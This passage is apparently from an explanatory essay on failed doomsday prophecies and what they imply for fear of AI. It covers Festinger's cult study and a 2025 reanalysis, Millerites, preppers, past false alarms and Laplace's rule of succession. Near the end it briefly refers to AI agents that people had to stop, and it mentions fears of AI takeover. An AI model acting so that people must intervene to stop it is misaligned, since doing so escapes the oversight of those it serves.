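Ben Landau-Taylor argues in Palladium that careful intellectuals are protected in the same way, because they describe possible scenarios and are never publicly wrong when those scenarios don't happen. Forecasters can fix this by giving a probability, a date and an event that other people can recognize. Those details would have been more useful than a numbered list of days to a family that sold its city home in June because it might be the last chance.

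### After the date passes

The standard account of failed prophecy is *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. They and their assistants secretly joined a small group around Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago. She said that beings from space had told her a flood would destroy much of the country on 21 December 1954, and that a flying saucer would rescue her followers. No saucer came, and before dawn she said she had received a message that the group's faith had saved the world. According to the book, believers who had avoided publicity now called newspapers and tried to win converts. Festinger explained this by cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding beliefs that conflict with each other or with the facts. He argued that recruiting others made the failed belief easier to keep.

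Generations of students learned this story, but in 2025 Thomas Kelly published a very different account in the *Journal of the History of the Behavioral Sciences*, based on newly opened papers from Festinger's archive. Kelly found that the group had been seeking converts well before the predicted date and that most members gave up the belief soon afterwards. He also found that the researchers had interfered, for example by inventing psychic messages. Riecken had posed as a spiritual authority and influenced what happened on the crucial night. Festinger's claim about recruiting therefore rests on very poor evidence, although many other experiments support cognitive dissonance. Martin herself went on reporting messages from space beings for decades under the name Sister Thedra, so a failed date doesn't always end a belief.

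A less famous study looked at behavior closer to prepping. In 1960, more than 100 members of a Pentecostal church in the American Southwest spent 42 days in underground shelters, waiting for a nuclear war. The psychologists Jane Hardyck and Marcia Braden interviewed them afterward. The members had kept their faith and decided that God had been testing them and using them to warn others, but they did not start recruiting.

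Other believers have set a new date or reinterpreted the prophecy. When Judgment Day failed to arrive in May 2011, Camping said that it had happened spiritually and that the physical end would come in October. It didn't, and the following year he called his prediction sinful. Followers of the American preacher William Miller expected Christ to return on 22 October 1844. Many left the movement afterwards, but some concluded that the date marked an event in heaven. The Seventh-day Adventist Church, which now has more than 20 million members, grew out of this group.

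Preppers who never predicted a date don't have to explain why collapse hasn't come. If they see their supplies as insurance, they have no more reason to give them up after a quiet year than a homeowner has to cancel a policy after a year without a fire. A prepper who told friends that AI would take over by a certain summer has more to explain, but can still say that the warnings delayed it or that the companies are hiding it. Many whose date has passed will probably talk about it less. Landau-Taylor thinks the public loses interest in each technological apocalypse after about 20 or 30 years, without anyone having refuted it. If he is right, popular fear of AI may last into the 2040s even if nothing happens.

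### What past false alarms show

Critics of AI warnings often point to past predictions of disaster that failed. *The Doomsday Cult Finds Its Latest Boogeyman* (2026), an editorial on the conservative site Issues & Insights, answered Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic with a list of older predictions. Its best example is the biologist Paul Ehrlich, who wrote in 1970 that 100 to 200 million people a year would starve to death during the next decade, but nothing close to that happened.

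The other examples are weaker. The editors quote Jimmy Carter's 1977 warning that the world could use up its proven oil reserves by the end of the 1980s, but Carter was describing what would happen if consumption kept rising by 5 percent a year. They also quote Greta Thunberg's 2018 post that climate change would wipe out humanity unless people stopped using fossil fuels within five years. She was passing on another person's warning, which gave five years as the time left to act, so although it may well be wrong, people still being alive doesn't refute it.

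Some dangers faded because people dealt with them. Landau-Taylor lists smog, acid rain and damage to the ozone layer among the problems that industry solved with filters and substitute chemicals. Much of the Y2K repair work also prevented real problems. People who count such cases as false alarms will underestimate the next real danger, but if they credit the warnings every time a predicted disaster doesn't happen, they will never recognize a false alarm.

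The record of failed predictions justifies starting from a low probability. A formula by the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace says that if something has failed to happen in each of n similar cases, its chance in the next case is 1 in n + 2. After 20 failed predictions of collapse, the chance that the next one is right would be 1 in 22, or about 4.5 percent. Reaching the superforecasters' 0.4 percent for extinction by AI would take 248 failures. The formula is only a rough guide, because it gives a radio preacher's prediction the same weight as a computer scientist's, but 20 failures alone are a weaker argument than they sound.

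The estimate should then change with evidence about the particular danger, such as what AI agents have done and how quickly people stopped them. By 2005, people in New Orleans had good reason to be tired of warnings. Hundreds of thousands had fled Hurricane Georges in 1998 and Hurricane Ivan in 2004, and both storms turned away from the city. But these near misses had not strengthened the levees when Hurricane Katrina arrived in the summer of 2005.
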